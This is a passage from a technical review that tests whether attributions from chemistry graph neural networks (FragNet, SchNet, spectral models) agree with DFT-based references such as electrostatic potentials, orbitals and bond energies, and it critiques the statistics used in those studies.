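The most direct way to use a physical reference is to train a model, compute its explanations, and compare them with DFT calculations on some of the molecules. Because the DFT results aren't used in training, any agreement can't come from shared labels. A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States did this with FragNet, a graph neural network that it published in 2024 and revised in 2025. The model predicted solubility in water, and the team compared its explanations with the electrostatic potential on each molecule's surface.

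### How FragNet works

FragNet represents each molecule as four linked graphs. The atom graph is the usual one, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In the bond graph, the nodes are bonds, and an edge joins any two bonds that share an atom. The fragment graph has a node for each fragment, a larger piece of the molecule such as a ring system or a carbonyl group, and the connection graph has a node for each link between fragments. The team divided molecules into fragments using the BRICS rules, which cut the kinds of bond that chemists commonly form when they assemble a molecule. A salt has no covalent bond between its ions, so FragNet adds virtual connections from every fragment of one ion to every fragment of the other.

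The network first updates the bond graph and uses the results as edge features in the atom graph. It then updates the atom features and sums them within each fragment to get that fragment's initial features. The connection graph supplies the edge features for the fragment graph. The network uses both the atom graph and the fragment graph to make its final prediction.

Each update uses attention:

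new h(i) = Σ α(i,j) · W h(j), summed over the neighbours j of node i

α(i,j) = exp(s(i,j)) / Σ exp(s(i,k)), summed over the neighbours k of node i

Here h(i) is the list of numbers at node i, W is a learned matrix, and s(i,j) is a score the network computes from the two nodes and the edge between them. The four graphs give users attention weights for atoms, bonds, fragments and connections.

FragNet also provides masking contributions, computed by leaving out a fragment's features. A positive value means the fragment raises the predicted solubility. Fragments with benzene-like rings contributed negatively whatever else was attached to them, while hydroxyl groups and small amine groups contributed positively on average. Carbonyl groups are polar, but most of their contributions fell between −0.5 and 0, and they were positive when the carbonyl was next to an OH or NH₂ group. The team thinks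 the neighbouring fragments probably explain this pattern.

### The electrostatic check

For the check, the team picked molecules whose solubility FragNet had predicted accurately. They optimised each geometry with B3LYP/def2-SVP, then ran a further calculation on that geometry with the larger basis set def2-TZVP, treating the surrounding water as a uniform medium. A program called Multiwfn gave the potential on the molecular surface. The team counted the surface as polar wherever the absolute value of the potential was above 10 and as non-polar where it was below 10. They then computed a ratio for each fragment:

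NPR = non-polar area / polar area

A fragment with 30 Å² of non-polar surface and 10 Å² of polar surface would have an NPR of 3. Calculating a fragment's NPR requires dividing the molecule's surface among its fragments. *Multi-Residue Method for the Analysis of Stilbene Estrogens in Milk* mentions that Multiwfn can do this.

The study gives the cutoff of 10 without a unit, but the unit is almost certainly kcal/mol. Ten atomic units would be more than 6,000 kcal/mol, far above any potential on a molecular surface. Ten kJ/mol would be only 2.4 kcal/mol, so nearly everything would count as polar. Other users of Multiwfn also report potentials in kcal/mol. For example, *Hydrolysis Mechanism of Carbamate Methomyl by a Novel Esterase PestE* reports −60.9 kcal/mol near one oxygen atom.

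The team expected fragments with a high NPR to have negative or small contributions. They tabulated both quantities for 16 molecules and saw this trend "in some molecules", most clearly in very hydrophobic ones. The average fragment contribution was −1.19 in molecules with an overall NPR above 1, meaning that more than half of the surface was non-polar, and −0.35 in molecules with an overall NPR below 1. Because solubility is on a logarithmic scale here, hiding an average fragment raised the predicted solubility about 15-fold in the first group and about twofold in the second.

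### Averages over whole molecules

The difference between −1.19 and −0.35 is weak evidence that the contributions track polarity, because it would probably appear even if the contributions were useless for telling fragments apart. In an invented example with two molecules of four fragments each, an accurate model predicts a log solubility of −5 for the greasy molecule, −2 for the polar one and −1 for an empty input. An attribution method that ignores the chemistry and splits the difference from the empty input equally among the fragments would give each fragment (−5 + 1)/4 = −1.0 in the greasy molecule and (−2 + 1)/4 = −0.25 in the polar one. The averages differ in the expected direction, although the scores don't show which fragment matters.

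Masking contributions don't have to add up in this way, but they roughly do if the fragments don't interact much in the model. FragNet's results for cancer drugs show a similar pattern, though they were not compared with a potential. Of four drugs tested on the same type of breast cancer cell, the three with high response values (about 4.1 to 4.5) had average fragment contributions between −0.089 and −0.095, while the one with a low response (−0.66) had an average of −0.24. Average contributions seem to follow the predicted value, whatever property the model predicts.

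An attribution map is supposed to show which parts of a molecule make it soluble or insoluble, so the test should compare fragments within each molecule. The natural statistic would be a rank correlation between NPR and contribution within each of the 16 molecules. The study reports no correlation, and seeing the trend in some molecules is weak evidence because it could easily occur by chance. Random contributions would put three fragments in the expected order one time in six, so if every molecule had three fragments, two or three of the 16 would match perfectly by chance. With two fragments per molecule, about eight would.

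The team's expectation is also rather hard to violate. It allows a non-polar fragment to have a negative or small contribution, so only a large positive one would count clearly against the model. The potential near a carbonyl oxygen is usually strongly negative, which should give the carbonyl group a low NPR, yet the group's contribution is typically a little below zero. This mismatch doesn't count as a failure because the expectation covers only fragments with a high NPR.

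Another concern is the choice of accurately predicted molecules. For their fragment statistics, the team kept only test molecules with an error below 0.1, reasoning that low errors identify cases where the model has correctly inferred how structure determines the property. But a prediction can also be accurate by luck. On the solubility dataset ESOL, FragNet had a root-mean-square error of 0.88, compared with 0.92 for the best competing model. If errors of that size follow a normal distribution, about 9% of predictions will fall within 0.1 of the measured value, and many of those will be lucky. (The fragment statistics come from a model trained on a larger solubility dataset, so the share there may be different.) The selection also leaves out badly predicted molecules, where a chemist would most want to know whether the explanation can be trusted.

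The study gives no error bars for the two averages. With 16 molecules in the table, a few large hydrophobic ones could account for much of the difference.

### The cutoff and the ratio

A better statistic would still depend on how the surface is divided into polar and non-polar parts. Schaftenaar and de Vlieg (2012), in *Quantum mechanical polar surface area*, met this problem when using the potential to predict how much of a drug the human gut absorbs. They found that narrow limits made benzene rings count as polar, because the potential is positive at the hydrogens around a ring's edge and negative on its faces. In diazepam, this happened with an upper limit of 0.01 atomic units (about 6 kcal/mol). They finally classed potentials between −0.025 and +0.043 atomic units (about −16 to +27 kcal/mol) as non-polar, on a surface close to the usual van der Waals one.

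FragNet's limits of −10 and +10 kcal/mol are well inside that range. Schaftenaar and de Vlieg tuned their limits to fit the absorption data, so other limits are defensible too, but with a cutoff of 10 kcal/mol, part of a benzene ring probably counts as polar.

This matters for FragNet because aromatic rings are among the fragments with the most negative contributions. If a hydrocarbon chain has a higher NPR than a ring in the same molecule, a model that correctly gives the ring the more negative contribution will look wrong. Repeating the analysis with several cutoffs would show how much the results depend on the cutoff of 10.

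The ratio also doesn't account for fragment size. A methyl group and a long hydrocarbon chain may both have almost entirely non-polar surfaces, but masking the chain should change the predicted solubility much more. Roth found, for example, that a four-carbon chain lowers the prediction more than a three-carbon one. The non-polar area in square ångströms would be a fairer match for a masking contribution than a ratio of areas. It would also avoid dividing by zero when a fragment has no polar surface.

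The non-polar share is a reasonable descriptor for whole molecules. *Reliable and accurate prediction of basic pKa values in nitrogen compounds* (Alcázar, Misad Saide and Campodónico, 2023) uses it as a measure of hydrophobicity in a formula for the basicity of amines. On its own, it had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured values. This doesn't show that it works for fragments of a molecule, because the potential over one fragment includes the effects of all the others.

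Comparing explanations with electrostatic potentials works worst for ions. A single unit charge produces a potential of 33 kcal/mol at a distance of 10 Å, so almost every fragment of a lone ion would count as polar, including the hydrocarbon parts. Schaftenaar and de Vlieg calculated a polar area of 199 Å² for the negative ion of the drug sulfasalazine and 56 Å² for the neutral molecule. Adding a counterion reduces the problem but makes the result depend on the counterion's position. This type of check is therefore poorly suited to salts, although handling them is one of FragNet's main advertised strengths.

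A molecule's shape can cause the opposite error. In the optimised structure of neutral sulfasalazine, a hydroxyl hydrogen points at an oxygen of the carboxyl group. Their potentials cancel, so Schaftenaar and de Vlieg's method classed the surface there as non-polar. In water, both groups might well turn outwards and form hydrogen bonds with the solvent. Positive contributions from a solubility model would then be correct for these groups but would not match the potential computed for that one structure.

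The level of theory seems to matter less. When Schaftenaar and de Vlieg compared three basis sets, the polar areas of three drugs varied by about 1%, 2% and 5%. Switching from the older Hartree–Fock method, which tends to overestimate polarity, to B3LYP lowered the polar area by about 10%.

The FragNet study also doesn't test whether the DFT calculation adds anything to a simple count of polar atoms. The usual polar surface area needs no quantum mechanics, because it adds up the surface belonging to nitrogen, oxygen and the hydrogens attached to them. Schaftenaar and de Vlieg found that their quantum-mechanical version initially predicted absorption less well than this simple one. For neutral molecules, its linear correlation with absorption was only 0.30 on the surface closest to the van der Waals surface. The correlation rose to 0.84 once they removed the protons that carboxylic acids lose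 in the gut. A potential computed for the wrong form of a molecule can therefore be a worse reference than the simple surface area.

In FragNet's check, the contributions have the expected sign for strongly non-polar fragments in several molecules, so there is no sign of a gross error such as a reversed subtraction or a model that treats hydrocarbon groups as helpful. The results are consistent with a model that has learned something about polarity, but they don't establish that the contributions rank the fragments of a given molecule correctly.

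### Attention weights without a reference

The team compared the potential only with the masking contributions, so they did not check FragNet's attention weights. Most of the discussion of the study's main example is about these weights. The example is a hydrochloride salt with a naphthalene ring system, an ether oxygen and a positively charged nitrogen. Some of the weights are plausible. For example, the largest atom weights are near the charged nitrogen, which interacts strongly with water.

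Other weights were more surprising, and the team looked for chemical reasons after seeing them. Three carbon–carbon bonds near the nitrogen had the largest bond weights. For two, the team suggests that bulky neighbouring groups crowd the nitrogen, or that electrons flow towards it. For the third, they suggest the ether oxygen may be pulling electrons from one side and donating them to the ring system on the other. The strongest connection weight was between the charged nitrogen's fragment and a two-carbon group next to the ether oxygen. They say the reasons are unclear, but the two-carbon group may be shielding the nitrogen.

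The team reasonably presents these ideas as hypotheses, but one could just as easily produce similar explanations for a different set of bonds. An ether oxygen can both withdraw and donate electrons, so it can be used to explain a high weight on almost any nearby bond. DFT could test some of the proposals. For example, one could replace the ether oxygen with a CH₂ group, recalculate the electron density and check whether the charge near the nitrogen changes as the shielding explanation predicts. A positive result would confirm only the chemistry, and one would still need to change the model's input to find out whether the network uses it.

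*FragmentNet* (2025), which describes a different model with a similar name, interprets attention maps for two molecules using only textbook chemistry. One of the molecules easily enters the brain from the blood and consists of a benzene ring, a three-carbon chain and an amine group. Its map shows strong attention on the amine, which the study links to hydrogen bonding and transport proteins, and some on the ring, which it links to passage through fatty membranes. The amine and the ring contain seven of the ten non-hydrogen atoms, so a chemist could find an explanation for most possible maps. Hydrogen bonding also tends to make it harder for molecules to enter the brain, so strong attention on the amine would have seemed equally sensible for a molecule that stays out.

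### Bond strengths and the ignition of fuels

Testing many molecules with a rule fixed in advance makes it harder to fit an interpretation to the results afterwards. *Investigating Chemical Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Atom-wise Shapley Additive Explanations* does this for the cetane number, which measures how readily a diesel fuel ignites. Burning often starts when the weakest bond in a molecule breaks, so the study tests whether the atoms of that bond have extreme attribution scores. The reference bond energies are predictions from ALFABET, a machine-learning model, rather than new quantum-chemical calculations.

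To get the attributions, the researchers cut their five-layer network after the fourth layer and applied SHAP to the remaining part. SHAP gives a score s(j) for each of the 64 components of the network's internal representation. The researchers then divide each score among the atoms in proportion to the atoms' activations a(i,j):

C(i) = Σ s(j) · a(i,j) / A(j), summed over the components j

where A(j) is the sum of a(i,j) over all atoms i. They checked that the atom scores add up to the predicted cetane number, apart from a constant, and treat this as support for the method. But for each component, the atoms' shares a(i,j)/A(j) always add up to 1, so any other way of dividing s(j) completely would pass the same test. The activations also come after four rounds of message passing, so an atom's score can reflect structure up to four bonds away.

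For 46.2% of the 630 molecules, the atom with the highest or lowest score was part of the weakest bond. When the researchers accepted any of the five weakest bonds, the figure rose to 81.9%. They call these percentages significantly high, but judging that requires a chance baseline. If the scores were random, the highest- or lowest-scoring atom in a molecule with ten non-hydrogen atoms would belong to a particular bond 38% of the time, because the probability that neither does is (8 × 7)/(10 × 9), or 62%. With eight such atoms, the chance rate is 46%, about the same as the reported 46.2%.

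For five bonds the baseline is higher still. Five bonds in a molecule without rings touch at least six atoms, so in a ten-atom molecule the chance of a match is at least 1 − (4 × 3)/(10 × 9) = 87%, above the reported 81.9%. Larger molecules have lower baselines, so the comparison depends on the sizes of the 630 molecules. Shuffling the scores among the atoms of each molecule many times and recounting the matches would settle it.

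Accepting both the highest and the lowest score roughly doubles the chance of a match, but the researchers give a chemical reason for doing so. The score should be negative if breaking the weakest bond produces a stable radical (a fragment with an unpaired electron), because the fuel should then be less reactive, and positive if the radical is unstable. This prediction is sharper than the matching test because it specifies the sign. The study illustrates this with five matched molecules. The two aromatic ones form stabilised radicals and have negative scores at the weakest bond, while the other three have positive scores. Applying the sign rule to all 630 molecules, including those without a match, would be a much stronger test than the match percentages.

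## Explanations compared with the calculation that produced the training data

Polarity and bond strength each account for only part of the property that the model predicts. Spectroscopy allows a closer comparison because a program that computes a spectrum also computes which electrons move at each peak. Researchers can train a network on the spectra and check its explanations against the electron movements.

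### X-ray absorption

When a molecule absorbs an X-ray photon, an electron can move from a core orbital, a small orbital close to a nucleus, to an empty one. At the carbon K-edge, the electron comes from a carbon atom's innermost (1s) orbital, which is so compact that chemists can usually tell which carbon the electron left. The empty orbital typically spreads over a few nearby atoms. Each peak therefore belongs to identifiable atoms, and its energy depends on their surroundings. The orbitals are also much more directly related to the predicted spectrum than polarity is to solubility, because the program builds the spectrum by adding up these electron movements, or excitations.

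### How orbitals become labels for atoms

Kotobi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Explainability into Graph Neural Network Models*, used this approach on small organic molecules from QM9, a standard collection of molecules with up to nine non-hydrogen atoms. The article reports 56,000 molecules in its methods section but 65,000 in its conclusion. The larger number is probably a mistake, because the published data, *QM9-XAS database of 56k QM9 small organic molecules* (2023), contain 56,000 (50,000 for training and validation and 6,000 for testing).

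The spectra came from time-dependent DFT, an extension of DFT to excited states, with B3LYP/TZVP. The team broadened each line to a width of 0.8 eV and recorded the intensity at 100 energies between 270 and 300 eV. They trained three networks to predict these 100 numbers, each with three rounds of message passing:

- GCN combines the neighbours' numbers using fixed weights and ignores the features of the bonds.
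- GATv2 learns attention weights for the neighbours.
- GraphNet also keeps numbers for the bonds and for the molecule as a whole.

The team explained all three with class activation maps (CAM). Since the output layer has one unit per energy, CAM gives each atom a score at each of the 100 energies. Adding up an atom's scores across the width of a peak gives that atom one score for the peak.

To get the reference, the team weighted each atom's share of the orbitals by the strength of the excitations in the peak. In symbols, this amounts to

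core weight of atom i = Σ fₙ · cₙ(i)

empty-orbital weight of atom i = Σ fₙ · eₙ(i)

where both sums run over the excitations n in the peak, fₙ is the oscillator strength (how strongly the molecule absorbs at that excitation), and cₙ(i) and eₙ(i) are the shares of the core orbital and the empty orbital that lie on atom i. Atoms with enough weight get the label 1 and the rest get 0.

Suppose a peak in a hypothetical molecule's spectrum contains two excitations, with strengths of 0.06 and 0.02. The stronger one moves an electron from a nitrile carbon into an empty orbital that lies 50% on that carbon, 40% on the nitrogen and 10% on a neighbouring carbon. The weaker one moves an electron from a carbonyl carbon into an empty orbital that lies 60% on that carbon, 30% on the oxygen and 10% on the same neighbouring carbon.

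| Atom | Core weight | Empty-orbital weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nitrile carbon | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 0.024 |
| Carbonyl carbon | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Neighbouring carbon | 0 | 0.008 |
| Oxygen | 0 | 0.006 |

With a cutoff of 0.010, three atoms count as relevant to the empty orbitals, and with a cutoff of 0.005, all five do. The article doesn't state the cutoff it used. The shares also depend on the choice of partition. The labels are therefore less exact than the excitations they are based on, especially for the empty orbitals.

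### Accuracy and agreement

Kotobi and colleagues measure the error of a predicted spectrum relative to the total intensity of the computed one. They use the attribution AUC, averaged over the peaks, to measure how well the explanations agree with the orbital labels.

| Network | Mean spectral error | Attribution AUC | Mean error after adding a methyl group | Change in AUC, core orbitals | Change in AUC, empty orbitals |
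| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GATv2 | 0.031 | Medians above 0.7 | 0.18 | −30% | −30% |
| GraphNet | 0.042 | Medians above 0.7 | 0.13 | More than −40% | −25% |
| GCN | 0.047 | Average near 0.5 | 0.18 | More than −40% | −35% |

In the best cases, the attributions matched the calculation closely. In one molecule with a nitrile group at one end and an amide group at the other, the lowest peak contains three excitations, two starting at the nitrile carbon and one at the amide. GATv2's attributions highlighted the nitrile at the energy of the first two and the amide at the energy of the third. In another molecule, GATv2 predicted a peak near 288 eV accurately, and its AUC for the empty orbitals was 0.88. For a peak near 292 eV, where the predicted intensity was off by about 10%, the AUC was only 0.52.

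An AUC of 0.7 is harder to interpret, because the study compares it only with the 0.5 expected from random scores. Every core orbital at the carbon K-edge is on a carbon, so a method that only distinguished carbon from other elements would also beat 0.5. Suppose a molecule has six carbons and three other heavy atoms, and a peak starts at two of the carbons. If every carbon scores 1 and every other atom scores 0, each relevant carbon outranks the three non-carbon atoms and ties with the four irrelevant carbons. With each tie counted as half, the AUC is (3 + 2)/7 = 0.71. With seven carbons and two other heavy atoms, it is 0.64.

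Much of the agreement for core orbitals could therefore come from distinguishing carbon from oxygen and nitrogen. Computing the AUC among the carbons alone would remove this effect. The baseline is less clear for the empty orbitals because these often extend onto nitrogen or oxygen.

The team also sorted the test molecules into ten equal groups by spectral error. In the group with the lowest errors, GATv2 had an average AUC of 0.83 for the empty orbitals and 0.70 for the core orbitals. Both fell to about 0.6 in the group with the highest errors. GraphNet's AUCs also fell, while GCN's stayed near 0.5 throughout. The team infers that a model that predicts spectra better also represents the orbitals better. That may be right, but some molecules could be harder on both measures. If many excitations overlap in a peak, the spectrum is harder to predict and the labels depend more on the cutoff.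 Comparing molecules with similar numbers of excitations per peak would help separate the two explanations.

### Spectra of single carbons

The team also compared a carbon's CAM scores, treated as a spectrum over energy, with the spectrum that time-dependent DFT gives for that carbon alone. This comparison needs no labels. For one sample molecule, GATv2's scores matched the main features of the single-carbon spectra but missed some peaks, and the match was poor for the carbon next to a hydroxyl group.

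This seems a better test than the AUC because it needs neither a cutoff nor a rule for dividing orbitals. The calculation determines each carbon's spectrum, and the molecule's spectrum is their sum. One molecule is too few, though, and the team notes that computing single-carbon spectra for a whole dataset takes more resources. However, Shibata, Kikumasa and colleagues (2022), in *Simulated carbon K edge spectral database of organic molecules*, had already published spectra for 117,340 carbon sites in 22,155 molecules, as well as whole-molecule spectra. One could train a network on the whole-molecule spectra and check its atom scores against the site spectra.

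### Molecules with an extra methyl group

To test robustness, Kotobi and colleagues replaced a hydrogen with a methyl group in 40 test molecules and recalculated the spectra. The average error rose from about 0.03 for all three networks to 0.13 for GraphNet and 0.18 for the other two. Most of the new molecules were larger than any in the training set, which probably explains part of the increase.

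The AUC fell by between 25% and more than 40%. The fall for GCN is odd. If its AUC started near 0.5, a 35% drop would take it to about 0.33, but scores with no information about the relevant atoms would have stayed near 0.5. An AUC of 0.33 would mean that GCN systematically scores relevant atoms lower than irrelevant ones, perhaps because the added methyl group itself gets high scores. Or the 40 molecules may have started with higher AUCs than the test set as a whole.

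### Why GCN's attributions were at chance

GCN predicted spectra nearly as accurately as GraphNet, with an error of 0.047 against 0.042, but its attributions were no better than random. Kotobi and colleagues conclude that GCN failed to learn the underlying logic, following McCloskey and colleagues' earlier argument about networks with near-perfect predictions but a low AUC. Their conclusion is plausible because GCN has no access to bond lengths or bond types and may have to rely on cruder patterns.

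But CAM may also fail on this architecture because the activations it uses already mix information from different atoms. In a molecule with nine heavy atoms, three rounds of message passing can give each atom information from a large part of the molecule.

A small calculation shows how this can mislead. Take a chain of three atoms, A–B–C, in which only A carries a signal. In a standard GCN, each atom adds up its own signal and those of its neighbours, after dividing each by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ and dⱼ are the numbers of neighbours of the receiving and sending atoms, counting each atom as its own neighbour. Leaving out the learned weights and other operations, the signal spreads like this:

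| Round | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.340 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.222 |

After three rounds, B has the largest signal, although all of it came from A. CAM would rank B first, and a comparison with the orbitals would count this as an error even if the network had used the right atom. GATv2 can limit this mixing by giving some neighbours little attention, and GraphNet has other ways to pass along information from the rest of the molecule, so both may keep more of each atom's own information at that atom.

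Two of the study's results favour this second explanation. First, GCN's AUC is lower than a simple preference for carbon would give in the examples above, yet a network could hardly predict carbon spectra well without responding to which atoms are carbon. Second, if GATv2 had learned the physics and GCN hadn't, we would expect GATv2 to handle the added methyl groups better, but both had an average error of 0.18. However, Kotobi and colleagues cite earlier work in which CAM did well on graph networks for molecules, so CAM doesn't always fail.

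Changing the test molecules would show whether the fault lies with CAM or with GCN. One could replace individual atoms, recalculate the spectra and check whether each peak moves in the same way in GCN's predictions. The replacements should keep the molecules within the range of sizes in the training set. If GCN's peaks respond to the right atoms about as well as GATv2's do, CAM's explanations of GCN are wrong. If they respond to the wrong atoms, the team's conclusion is correct. A quicker first step would be to apply integrated gradients to the same trained GCN, since that method assigns credit to the input atoms before the network mixes information between them. An AUC of 0.7 would suggest that CAM is the problem, but another 0.5 would leave the question largely open.

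### What a shared calculation adds and removes

In the QM9-XAS data, the spectra and the atom labels come from the same output files. The labels are therefore relevant to the predicted property and share the training data's functional, basis set and molecular geometry. If an attribution disagrees with the orbitals, the cause must be the network, the attribution method or the conversion of orbitals into labels.

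However, the comparison can't reveal errors in the calculation itself. For example, one of the team's illustrations shows a peak at 277 eV, while measured carbon spectra usually begin at around 285 eV. Time-dependent DFT with functionals like B3LYP tends to place core excitations several eV too low. A uniform shift doesn't affect which atoms the peaks are assigned to. But if the error differed between functional groups, the calculation could put two peaks in the wrong order, and the network would learn that order. Its attributions could then match the calculated orbitals perfectly while assigning a measured peak to the wrong atom.

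Checking the physics requires measurements, but Kotobi and colleagues explain that comparing whole spectra with experiment is difficult because solvents, temperature and mixtures of conformers all affect the measured spectrum. They also point out that orbital labels could serve as a reference for models trained on experimental spectra. The reference would then be independent of the training data.

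In *Graph Neural Network Predictions of Carbon 1s Binding Energies with Near-Experimental Accuracy*, Fouda, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare a network's predictions with experiment for a simpler quantity, the energy needed to remove a 1s electron from a particular carbon. They trained the network on calculated values for 8,637 carbons in 2,116 small molecules and collected 570 measured values from 113 other molecules. They used half of the measurements to choose the model's settings and the other half for the final test, where the average error was 0.33 eV. The calculation itself had an average error of 0.27 eV on 21 molecules in an earlier benchmark, so the network probably adds little error of its own. Both errors are small compared with the standard deviation of the training values, which was 1.65 eV.

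This network is trained to predict a value for each carbon, so the test checks whether those values are physically correct, not whether an explanation is faithful. The team also found that giving each atom a feature for its neighbours' electronegativity made the network depend less on the number of message-passing rounds. CAM might also work better on a shallower network of this type, because the activations would mix less.

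### Zinc chloride solutions

*Deciphering the Solvation Structure of Aqueous ZnCl2 Solutions from X-ray Absorption Spectra* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of comparison to a liquid. Zinc chloride solutions are candidate battery electrolytes. Six water molecules typically surround each zinc ion in dilute solution. In very concentrated solution, chloride ions replace much of the water, and each zinc ion often has only four neighbours.

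The team simulated the motion of the atoms, calculated spectra for about 2,000 zinc sites using DFT, and trained a graph network on them. After three rounds of message passing, the network uses only the zinc atom's numbers to predict the spectrum at 200 energies. This suits the physics because the electron always leaves the zinc. Other recent models have a similar design. For example, *XANE(3)* (Grizzi, Pretzie and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that takes the absorbing atom as an input and was trained on 617,203 spectra covering 88 elements. For such models, there is no point in testing whether an attribution finds the atom that the electron left, but the influence of the surrounding atoms can still be tested.

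Cao and colleagues also compared the predicted spectra with their own measurements. In the most dilute solution, the main measured peak is at 9,668 eV. As the concentration rises, a second peak appears at 9,664.5 eV and eventually dominates. The network's predictions reproduce this change. The team had shifted and rescaled the predicted spectra to fit the measurements and corrected them for further electronic excitations. They made the same adjustments at every concentration, so the adjustments can't have created the trend. This comparison gives the predicted spectra experimental support, which the QM9-XAS study lacked.

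The team explained the model's predictions using integrated gradients computed from each atom's initial features, which avoids CAM's mixing problem because those features depend only on the atom's element. They compared the scores with the partial density of states, which gives how many empty states of a given orbital type there are at each energy. At energies where zinc's 4p orbitals and a neighbour's p orbitals both have a large density, the team takes them to be hybridized, or mixed. The densities came from the same kind of DFT calculation as the training spectra.

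When six water molecules surround the zinc, the oxygen scores peak at about 9,664 and 9,668 eV, where zinc's orbitals mix with those of oxygen. When the zinc has four neighbours, mostly chloride, the chlorine scores peak at about 9,665 eV, where zinc's orbitals mix with those of chlorine.

The team judged the match by the positions of the peaks in six representative structures and gave no numerical measure of the agreement. Peak positions are a fairly weak test. The calculated spectrum closely follows the density of zinc's empty p orbitals, so the two peak at about the same energies. Attribution scores also tend to be large where the predicted intensity is large. The scores could therefore line up with the orbitals even if the shares attributed to oxygen and chlorine were wrong. Comparing chlorine's share of the score with its share of the orbitals at each energy, for all 2,000 sites, would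 be more informative.

The team's other analysis addresses this division more directly. Its baseline is the average of the initial features of oxygen and chlorine instead of zeros, so a positive score means that having this element rather than the other raises the intensity. Oxygen's scores were positive at 9,669 to 9,671 eV and negative near 9,665 eV, and chlorine's were roughly the reverse. Some of this symmetry comes from the choice of baseline, because the step from a halfway point to oxygen is exactly the opposite of the step to chlorine. If the network responded linearly, the two elements' scores for a given site would be equal in size and opposite in sign, regardless of what it had learned.

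The signs would not automatically change at these energies, which fit the physics. The empty orbitals involving chlorine have lower energies than those involving oxygen, and in the DFT spectra a bump at about 9,671 eV grows with the number of oxygen neighbours. The match is incomplete for zinc with five water molecules and one chloride. The chlorine score peaks at 9,666 eV, where the DFT spectrum has a shoulder, but the network's spectrum has no distinct shoulder there, only a somewhat higher intensity than without the chloride.

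### Changing bond lengths

Cao and colleagues also scored bond lengths, using a bond stretched by 0.05 Å as the baseline. If only one bond changes, the integrated gradient equals the difference between the network's predictions for the two lengths, so the score is a direct and faithful measure of the model's response.

The team found that stretching the bonds to zinc shifts spectral features to lower energies, as scattering theory predicts. The outgoing electron wave reflects off a neighbour at distance R and interferes with itself, contributing a term proportional to sin(2kR + 2η), where k is the electron's wavenumber and η is a phase shift. If η hardly changes, a peak stays at the same value of kR, so a larger R means a smaller k. The electron's energy above the edge is proportional to k², and therefore to 1/R². Stretching a bond from 2.05 to 2.10 Å should lower a feature 10 eV above the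 edge by about 0.5 eV. This comparison uses a general theory rather than the training calculation, but the team used the theory only to explain the direction of the shifts.

Pope, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Atomic Structure to X-ray Spectra*, went further and recalculated the spectra. They varied the distances from the iron in the protein cytochrome c to its sulfur and nitrogen neighbours, using an iron site that was not in their training data. The model with detailed information about all the atoms around the iron matched the recalculated changes better than the models without it. Changing the iron–sulfur distance had only a minor effect on the spectra, although sulfur is the heaviest neighbour. A chemist might well have expected the sulfur to score high and distrusted an attribution that scored it low.

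These comparisons still use the same calculation that produced the training data, so they can't expose errors in that calculation. But they don't need an attribution method to test whether the model responds correctly to a change in structure.

### Attention in other spectroscopic models

Infrared spectra have a similar internal reference, because the program that calculates them also calculates how the atoms move in each vibration. In *Latent Diffusion-Based 3D Molecular Recovery from Vibrational Spectra*, Wu, Leonardis and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find a molecule's three-dimensional structure from its infrared spectrum and its atoms. In the examples they show, the peaks in the model's attention to the spectrum matched the vibrations of carbon–nitrogen triple bonds (about 2,250 cm⁻¹) and O–H bonds (about 3,600 cm⁻¹). They confirmed these assignments with output from the program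 that had produced the spectra.

This is a qualitative check on a few molecules. Different layers of the model attended to different things, with some spreading their attention over the carbon atoms, so someone looking for a match has several maps to choose from. The two matches above come from the attention between the spectrum and the pairs of atoms. A version the team trained without this attention still found the right molecule for 91.9% of the spectra, compared with 95.3% for the full model. The attention evidently helps, but a model can get most of the information it needs in other ways.

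Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An explainable “family bucket” model for simultaneous prediction of K-edge XANES*, trained a network on 57,649 X-ray spectra of crystals, covering 20 metals. They explained the network using its attention scores and groups of neurons that respond to similar samples, and compared these groups to the specialised areas of the cerebral cortex. The comparison may help describe how the network is organised, but a quantum-chemical calculation could not confirm or refute it.

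## Charges, energies and weights formed inside the model compared with quantum chemistry

When GCN's attributions failed to match the orbitals, the fault could have been in the network or in CAM. Some networks avoid this ambiguity because they compute one latent number per atom and combine these numbers into the output with a known formula. Researchers can compare the numbers with quantum chemistry without using an attribution method.

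Schütt, Gastegger and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks*, studied two networks of this kind. A Behler–Parrinello network describes each atom's surroundings with functions of distances and angles that an expert designs in advance. SchNet learns its own description from the elements and positions of the atoms, using message passing. Both networks then turn each atom's description into a single number. To predict a molecule's energy, they add these numbers up:

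E = Σ Eᵢ

To predict its dipole moment, they treat the numbers as charges located at the atoms' positions rᵢ:

μ = Σ qᵢ rᵢ

The team trained both networks on 100,000 molecules from QM9, using energies and dipoles calculated with B3LYP but no atomic energies or charges. SchNet's average error was 0.35 kcal/mol for the energy and 0.025 debye for the dipole, compared with 0.77 kcal/mol and 0.073 debye for the Behler–Parrinello network.

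Schütt and colleagues call the per-atom values "ground truth" explanations because the network computes its prediction from them by a known formula. Many attribution methods instead redistribute a finished prediction among the inputs, which involves approximations. The team also gives a good argument against using gradients here. The gradient of the energy with respect to an atom's position is the force on that atom with its sign reversed, and in a stable molecule all the forces are zero, so a gradient map would make the positions seem unimportant.

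The team is right about the final step of the calculation. If the network gives an oxygen atom −6 eV, exactly −6 eV enters the sum. But the number at an atom, like a CAM score, also depends on other atoms. Suppose a network gives −2 eV to atom A and −3 eV to atom B, but would give B only −1 eV if A were hidden. The masking contribution of A is then −5 − (−1) = −4 eV, twice its latent energy. Both numbers describe the network correctly, but the masking contribution also includes A's effect on the energy given to B.

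### Many ways to share the same energy

An atom's share of the predicted energy can be faithful to the network's computation without being physical. Suppose one network assigns −2.0 eV to each hydrogen in water and −6.0 eV to the oxygen, while another assigns −2.1 eV and −5.8 eV. Both predict a total of −10.0 eV. Each set of shares is faithful to its own network, but at most one can match a given quantum-mechanical partition.

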